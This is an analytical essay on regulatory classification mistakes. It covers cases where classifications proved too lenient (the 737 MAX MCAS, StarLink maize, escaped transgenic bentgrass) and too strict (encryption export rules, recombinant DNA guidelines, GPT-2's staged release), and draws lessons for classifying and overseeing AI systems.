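In March 2016, Boeing changed its MCAS software to work at lower speeds and move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. Boeing had pilots assess the new version in a simulator and kept the same rating. The tests still didn't simulate a faulty sensor, so Boeing could hardly have learned how crews would cope with one.

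Boeing did much of the checking itself. The FAA lets some company employees do certification work on its behalf, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the plane. The agency had originally kept the main safety analyses covering MCAS, but it delegated their final approval to Boeing in the last months before it certified the plane in March 2017.

Boeing had a financial reason to make MCAS look routine. In 2013, its employees planned to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because they feared that stressing its novelty might lead to "greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to the plan.

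Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Boeing disputes parts of its account. Boeing says it told the FAA many times that MCAS had expanded, and its experts thought pilots could manage a faulty sensor. The committee says it is difficult to know whether Boeing meant to deceive anyone. But an international review found that some certification documents never described the expanded version, which is a serious failing whatever Boeing intended.

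On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out what to do, and the plane landed safely. The captain reported some of the warnings but didn't mention the switches the crew had used to stop MCAS from moving the tail. The next day a different crew took off in the same plane with the same fault, and all 189 people on board died.

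The FAA responded nine days later with an emergency order telling pilots to use those switches. The agency's own analysis, released by House Democrats and described by Good Morning America, estimated that an unchanged MCAS could cause more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's life of about 45 years. That averages about one every three years, but the second crash, of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, came little more than four months after the first and killed 157 people. The recorded data suggest that its crew used the switches but couldn't get the plane back into balance. The emergency order had relied on the same assumption as the original rating, that a crew could rescue the plane by following the right procedure.

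The FAA grounded the plane three days after the second crash. It required MCAS to use two sensors before flights could resume (Claims Journal, *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes*, 2020). An independent board reviewed the new design (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). The plane returned to service about 20 months after the grounding.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf. Before it delegates work on critical design features, it must also check assumptions about how people will respond.

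The most useful lesson for AI is that human oversight should be tested under realistic conditions. A company might rate an agent that pays invoices as low-risk because an accountant can freeze the account. To test that, it should let the failure reach her as it would in real life, perhaps as six separate complaints from suppliers on a Friday afternoon, rather than tell her the agent has malfunctioned and time how fast she freezes the account.

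Aviation regulators had advantages that AI regulators lack. They had an agreed scale for rating failures, crashes were impossible to overlook, and governments could ground every 737 MAX. If an AI developer rates its own system too leniently, there may be no such clear evidence of the mistake, and nobody could withdraw every copy of a published model.

### StarLink maize and creeping bentgrass

StarLink was a genetically modified maize that produced its own insecticide, a protein called Cry9C. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) couldn't rule out that the protein would cause allergies in people. In 1998, it granted StarLink a "split approval", which allowed farmers to grow it only for animal feed or industrial uses such as biofuel.

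The EPA asked a panel of outside scientists about the allergy risk, and in February 2000 they reported that the data were still inconclusive. That September, an outside group found StarLink in taco shells, as the Los Angeles Times' *StarLink Protein Discovered in Another Variety of Corn* reports, and a nationwide recall followed. The EPA had been careful about the allergy risk but too optimistic about keeping the grain separate. The Federation of American Scientists' *StarLink Corn* attributes this failure to the biology of maize and American crop handling. Dealers routinely mix grain from many farms, and the Pew Charitable Trusts point out that no established system existed for keeping particular lots separate.

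On 12 October 2000, the manufacturer, Aventis, asked the EPA to cancel StarLink's registration. *Statement by Stephen Johnson EPA Deputy Assistant Administrator for Pesticides* said that Aventis had clearly failed in its duty to restrict the maize to animal feed, but that the agency had no evidence of any allergic reaction and thought the risk was extremely low. The clearest damage was financial, and 16 state attorneys general pressed Aventis to compensate farmers and grain elevators.

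Farmers never planted StarLink on more than half a percent of the country's maize land, yet clearing it from the food supply took years. In October 2007, SeedQuest (2007) carried a notice that the EPA supported ending routine testing, after more than four million tests on four billion bushels. The EPA also stopped giving split approvals, which allowed a crop like maize for animals but not for people.

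A licence to use published weights "for research only" has the same weakness as a split approval. But StarLink maize was easier to get rid of than a published model would be, because inspectors could test a lorryload for Cry9C and the crop gradually disappeared once farmers stopped planting it.

Creeping bentgrass with a gene for surviving the weedkiller glyphosate escaped from a trial near Madras, Oregon, where growers planted 162 hectares of it in 2002. EPA researchers soon found that its pollen had fertilised test plants up to 21 km away. In *Pollen-mediated gene flow from transgenic perennial creeping bentgrass* (2017), Zapiola and Mallory-Smith report that they surveyed the area for four years and found the gene spreading by pollen every year. Up to 2.8% of the seedlings they tested had acquired the gene this way, and the grass had crossed with two other species.

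The US Department of Agriculture fined the developer, Scotts, $500,000 in 2007, but the grass still grew outside the trial. In 2017, the department deregulated the grass, which ended the legal requirement to contain it but did not remove the plants that had escaped.

The organisers of the trial had treated the planting as something they could end. A developer makes the same mistake if it tests a dangerous AI agent in an environment whose isolation nobody has tried to break. Model weights are easier to contain than pollen in one way, because they spread only if a person or an AI agent copies them. But a copy that gets out works just as well 10,000 km away as it does nearby.

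### Knowledge, incentives and later changes

When officials made these decisions, nobody knew whether Cry9C caused allergies or how mesh would behave in the pelvic floor over ten years. But the EPA could have learned from grain dealers that maize gets mixed, and Boeing had its worrying simulator result more than four years before the FAA certified the plane.

A lenient classification can also make it harder to discover that a product is riskier than assumed. Makers of prolapse mesh didn't need a clinical trial because the mesh was in class II, and without trials it took longer to find out that the mesh belonged in a higher class. An AI model in a low class may likewise get so little testing that its record looks clean. Regulators could reduce this risk by fully testing a small random sample of products from the lower classes each year.

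Incentives mattered most in the Boeing case, where written records show that employees wanted to avoid extra certification and training. Mesh manufacturers also gained from using the cheaper route, though the law allowed it. Developers who classify their own AI systems under EU law will have a similar reason to prefer the class with fewer requirements. Incentives explain less of the StarLink mistake. Aventis profited from selling the maize early, but nothing suggests that the EPA stood to gain from overestimating how well dealers could separate grain.

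Every one of these products except the bentgrass changed substantially after the first decision. Boeing revised MCAS so that it could move the tail about four times as far. A hernia mesh led, through a series of later products, to a pelvic implant. StarLink plantings grew from about 9,000 acres to 350,000 in two years, which made the crop much harder to keep separate from other corn. A rule requiring reclassification after a big change would help, but only if it also required a suitable test, since Boeing did reassess MCAS and reached the same wrong classification.

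Officials corrected mistakes fastest when the harm was sudden and obviously linked to the product. They grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, whereas prolapse mesh stayed on sale for over ten years after the first warning, and Makena for four years after its trial failed. Biased hiring software is more like mesh, because its victims are scattered. An epidemic would be as obvious as a plane crash, but it might not be obvious that a published model was linked to it.

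These cases are famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how often lenient classifications fail. The device studies give a better idea. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found that 6.2% of 3,194 cleared devices were recalled, but only 0.3% had a recall in the most serious category. In the larger sample of 28,246 cleared devices, 216 (about one in 131) had a recall that serious.

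Suppose the FDA had required premarket approval for all of them, and this had prevented all 216 of those failures. By the error-cost formula, the extra review would have been worthwhile only if a serious failure cost at least 130 times as much as an unnecessary review. That is easy to believe for a faulty heart implant, but not for most wheelchairs. The ratio would have to be even higher if the trials missed some of the faults.

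## Classifications that proved too strict

If the FDA demanded a clinical trial for every powered wheelchair, it would prevent few serious failures and keep many people waiting for a chair. Such mistakes are harder to document than crashes or recalls, because nobody keeps a list of what a rule prevented. Encryption software, recombinant DNA research and the language model GPT-2 are exceptions, because the people who imposed strict controls on them later relaxed those controls and recorded why.

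### Encryption software

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, the US government put strong encryption on its Munitions List alongside weapons, according to the American news outlet SAN (2026). Exporters needed a State Department licence. Officials feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use the software to hide their messages from US intelligence agencies. Nobody can recall software or model weights once they are published, so officials had a reason to require permission first.

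Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he called Snuffle. According to the appeals court opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, 1999), the State Department told him that he needed a licence for the program, for a paper explaining it and for a set of instructions in English. The program filled fewer than four printed pages and couldn't encrypt anything without a component called a hash function, which Bernstein had left out. Hash functions were publicly available, and the rules didn't control them. He wanted to show how easily somebody could turn a hash function into an encryption program, which the government treated as a weapon.

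Bernstein sued in February 1995. A few months later, the State Department said it didn't restrict the paper after all. In April 1996, Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code, the text that programmers write, counts as speech under the First Amendment.

That November, President Clinton moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department's list, which also covers civilian goods. The White House (1996) cited the growing civilian use of encryption to protect private data and the value of the market to the American economy. It still thought that criminals abroad could use encryption to threaten Americans, but the cost of restricting it, *C* in the error-cost formula, had changed.

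The move did little for Bernstein, who still needed a licence to post his code online. Under the new rules, anyone could export a printed book of source code but needed permission to export the same code on a floppy disk. Officials could refuse whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer the case to the president, who had no deadline. No court could review the final decision.

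*Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996) also removed a normal way of correcting export controls. Exporters could ordinarily argue that a control was pointless because foreigners could already buy something comparable elsewhere, which is an older form of the marginal-risk argument. Clinton declared that exports could do harm even when comparable products were available abroad, and that officials couldn't discuss the evidence in public or in court without revealing secrets. The Commerce Secretary could consider foreign products but didn't have to act on what he found.

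Patel ruled against the Commerce Department's rules too, in August 1997, and an appeals panel upheld her decision two to one in May 1999. Judge Betty Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow. It covered source code, which cryptographers use to explain their ideas, and a licensing scheme with no clear criteria, no firm time limit and no court review. The panel expressed no opinion on whether object code, the form a computer runs directly, is also speech. The dissenting judge thought that most people export encryption code to use it, not to discuss it, and a federal judge in Ohio had taken a similar view the year before.

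The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the appeals court withdrew even this narrow opinion in September 1999 so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back to Patel. In July 2003, more than eight years after Bernstein sued, she ruled that he no longer had standing to challenge the rules. The case therefore produced no final appellate ruling on whether the government may require a licence to publish source code. Weights resemble object code more than source code, because people can't read them as text, so the 1999 opinion would have left their status open even if it had stood.

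In January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* relaxed the rules. Anyone could post free, publicly available source code online without a review, as long as they told officials the web address by the time they posted. For many other products, a company could sell to private customers 30 days after filing a complete request unless officials objected, and it could appeal against a classification. Some sales to foreign governments still needed a licence, and embargoes on several countries remained.

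The earlier rules seem to have been too strict, since the government itself gave up most of them. The danger may still have been real, because outsiders would probably not know if the United States had lost valuable intelligence after 2000.

The old rules also did damage after they ended. To comply with them, software makers had built deliberately weak "export" encryption into products for foreign customers, and many websites went on supporting it. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* found that in April 2015, 8.4% of the top million secure websites still accepted one such weak method. An attacker who could interfere with a visitor's connection could trick the browser and the website into using it. Undoing what people built to comply with a strict rule may take much longer than repealing the rule.

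### Recombinant DNA research

In the early 1970s, scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms, which could, for example, allow bacteria to produce human insulin. Some worried that they might accidentally turn a harmless bacterium into a highly infectious one. Johnson (1982) describes the response in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*. In 1974, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences asked researchers to postpone certain experiments until somebody had assessed the hazards. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and recommended matching the precautions to each experiment's estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, turned their recommendations into guidelines in June 1976.

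The guidelines bound only scientists with NIH funding, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies followed them voluntarily. Experiments that seemed riskier required more secure laboratories and bacteria less able to survive outside them.

In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director who had issued the guidelines, admits that they clearly needed revision within six months. He blames part of the problem on the molecular biologists who wrote them, because they hadn't consulted enough experts on infection. Those experts knew how unlikely it was that *E. coli* K-12, the usual laboratory strain, could cause an epidemic, so some of the evidence for lighter rules existed before the guidelines were written.

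NIH had included no procedure for changing its guidelines on recombinant DNA research, and the revised version took effect only in January 1979. Until then, researchers needed NIH's approval for any change to a project already under way. Environmentalists sued to stop all recombinant DNA research, and another plaintiff sued to block a study designed to measure its risks. The second lawsuit failed in March 1978. If it had succeeded, scientists would have found it harder to get the evidence needed to relax the rules.

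The relaxation then went quickly:

- **January 1979:** NIH exempted many experiments that it now judged harmless, reduced the precautions for others and set up a procedure for further changes.
- **January 1980:** It lowered the laboratory requirements for many experiments with K-12, which about 80% of studies used. Many researchers now had to notify only a committee at their own institution.
- **November 1980:** It lowered the requirements again.
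- **July 1981:** It exempted research with K-12 and a few other organisms, after representatives of the local committees wrote to ask for a change.
- **April 1982:** It simplified the guidelines but kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding, and some experiments still needed review beforehand.

Fredrickson defends the original caution, arguing that scientists faced real uncertainty and paused before going ahead. That seems right, because the pause covered only certain experiments and the 1976 guidelines let much of the work continue under precautions, so scientists could keep learning about the risk. The mistake was to leave the rules in place for about two years after their author knew they needed changing. NIH had intended the classification to be provisional, but without a procedure for revising it, it worked much like a permanent one.

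Members of Congress introduced 12 bills on the subject in 1977 and 1978, including proposals to license laboratories or halt the research pending a risk assessment. None became law. If Congress had written the precautions into a statute, NIH might have needed a new act for each later change, which could have made the delay worse.

The flexible approach had its own weakness, because NIH was regulating research it also funded. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that the biochemist Erwin Chargaff considered this an irreconcilable conflict of interest. An agency in that position may relax its rules too readily. By 1982, though, many people thought experience had shown that the early risk estimates were exaggerated. By then NIH had also added non-biologists to its advisory committee and held its debates in public.

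### GPT-2

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model, trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it wouldn't release the full model because it feared malicious uses. It instead published a much smaller version as an experiment in "responsible disclosure".

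In May, OpenAI switched to releasing larger versions in stages. The February version had 124 million parameters, the May version had 355 million, and the August version had 774 million. In August, OpenAI said it planned to publish the full model, with 1.56 billion parameters, in a few months, unless people misused the 774-million version or its research partners found something alarming. It published the full model in November.

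By that time, other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. It reported that people found GPT-2's writing convincing, that extremists could fine-tune it to produce propaganda, and that software couldn't reliably detect its output. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers considered the decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. The sceptics can point out that the feared flood of fake text from GPT-2 didn't appear in the nine months the full model was withheld, and that withholding it achieved little once bigger models were public. If developers announce dangers that never appear, people may also take the next warning less seriously.

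Defenders of the delay can reply that it did little harm. Researchers waited nine months for one model and could study smaller versions in the meantime, while OpenAI got practice working with outside testers. The lack of misuse suggests that the danger was smaller than OpenAI feared, but OpenAI couldn't have known that in February. On balance the caution seems reasonable, though it was more useful as practice than as protection.

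A developer can't limit published weights to a share of users, as Gans's model would require, but it can publish a smaller, weaker model to everyone and observe the effects. This works only if people can learn something about the larger model's risks from the smaller one. People could judge from a small GPT-2 how a bigger one might be used to write spam. But if only the largest version of a model can help someone make a virus, releasing the smaller versions won't reveal that danger.

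### Ways to lower a classification

An expiry date would have helped with the NIH guidelines, because officials would have had to justify keeping them. An AI regulator could put a new kind of software agent in a strict class for 12 months, after which the class would lapse unless the regulator published evidence for renewing it. That default suits hosted systems, since officials can reimpose the restriction if they let it lapse by mistake. But a missed deadline shouldn't permit publication of model weights that might help with a virus attack. Expiry could instead trigger a review by somebody outside the agency, while the strict class stays in force for a few more weeks.

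The people a rule affects also need a way to ask for a lower class. The FDA's De Novo route provides one for new medical devices. A device with no similar predecessor on the market automatically goes into class III, the strictest class, even if it is harmless. A 1997 law lets its maker ask the FDA to move it to class I or II by showing that lighter controls, such as particular tests or warnings, would make it reasonably safe. If the FDA agrees, similar devices can usually follow through the cheaper 510(k) route. Until Congress changed the law in 2012, makers had to apply through the 510(k) route and be rejected before they could use De Novo.

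A De Novo route for AI would let officials start cautiously with something unfamiliar without treating every later version as equally unfamiliar. But it could suffer from the same gradual drift as the 510(k) route. It also creates a free-rider problem, because the first company pays for the evidence and its rivals benefit from the lower class, so each may wait for another to apply. NIH partly avoided this by letting the committees that worked with the rules every day push for changes. An AI regulator could accept petitions from universities, hospitals and other users.

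Clinton's order kept the evidence about foreign encryption secret, so an exporter could hardly dispute it. NIH, by contrast, published four volumes of records on recombinant DNA, totaling 4,015 pages. Its openness probably lengthened the revision, which involved two public hearings and 170 letters, but it gave opponents little reason to claim they had been ignored. An AI regulator could keep its most dangerous test results secret and still publish its evidence on whether comparable models were already available.

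### How to detect an over-classification

Accidents may eventually show that a product's classification was too lenient, but a classification that is too strict produces no such evidence. If an agency blocks 100 model releases, it will see no accidents from them whether five of the models were dangerous or none were. Officials may take the lack of accidents as proof that the rule works.

Complaints are a poor guide too, because most people don't know what they are missing. A patient whose doctor never had a better diagnostic tool can't report that it's missing. Companies know what they wanted to sell but may be afraid to annoy the officials who decide on their next application. Fletcher quotes a 1996 National Research Council report in which software vendors said they had "considerable incentive" not to complain about the export rules. Bernstein and the molecular biologists were unusual because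 they knew exactly what a rule was stopping them from doing and were willing to say so.

Better evidence comes from cases where a regulator has moved products to a less strict class. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared types of medical device that the FDA had moved to a less strict class with types that it hadn't. After the change, companies developed more and better technologies, new firms entered the market, and the prices of medical procedures fell. Severe injuries and other serious incidents did not increase.

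Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, summarised an earlier version of the results, in which the number of new products rose by 2.3 a year, from a base of only 0.5, when the FDA moved a type of device from class III to class II. Without the change, officials would have seen one new device every two years and might have concluded that nobody wanted to make more.

In a 2023 brief, Rogers estimated that moving about 2,500 types of class II device to a lower class could bring benefits of up to $55 billion a year. That figure assumes these devices would respond like those the FDA had already moved to a lower class. The FDA may have picked those because they had good safety records, in which case the rest could turn out worse. Fiedler described the early results on safety as mixed and somewhat noisy, so they are weaker evidence than the results on new products.

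An AI regulator could test lighter rules before reclassifying a whole group of systems. If 200 hosted customer-service agents were in a strict class, it could choose 40 at random, move them to lighter rules for six months, and compare their mistakes and usefulness with those of the other 160. It could stop the experiment early if the lighter rules led to more harm. It should also record how many applicants withdraw and which products companies launch only in other countries.

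Releasing dangerous weights at random would be reckless, but other countries' decisions may provide a substitute. Suppose a regulator refuses to let a developer publish a model in March, and a foreign company publishes an equally capable one in July. The regulator can then observe how people use the foreign model. If a year passes with many useful applications and no increase in hacking, it has a good reason to lower the class for models it restricted because of hacking. It would learn much less about the risk of epidemics, which are too rare for one quiet year to be reassuring.
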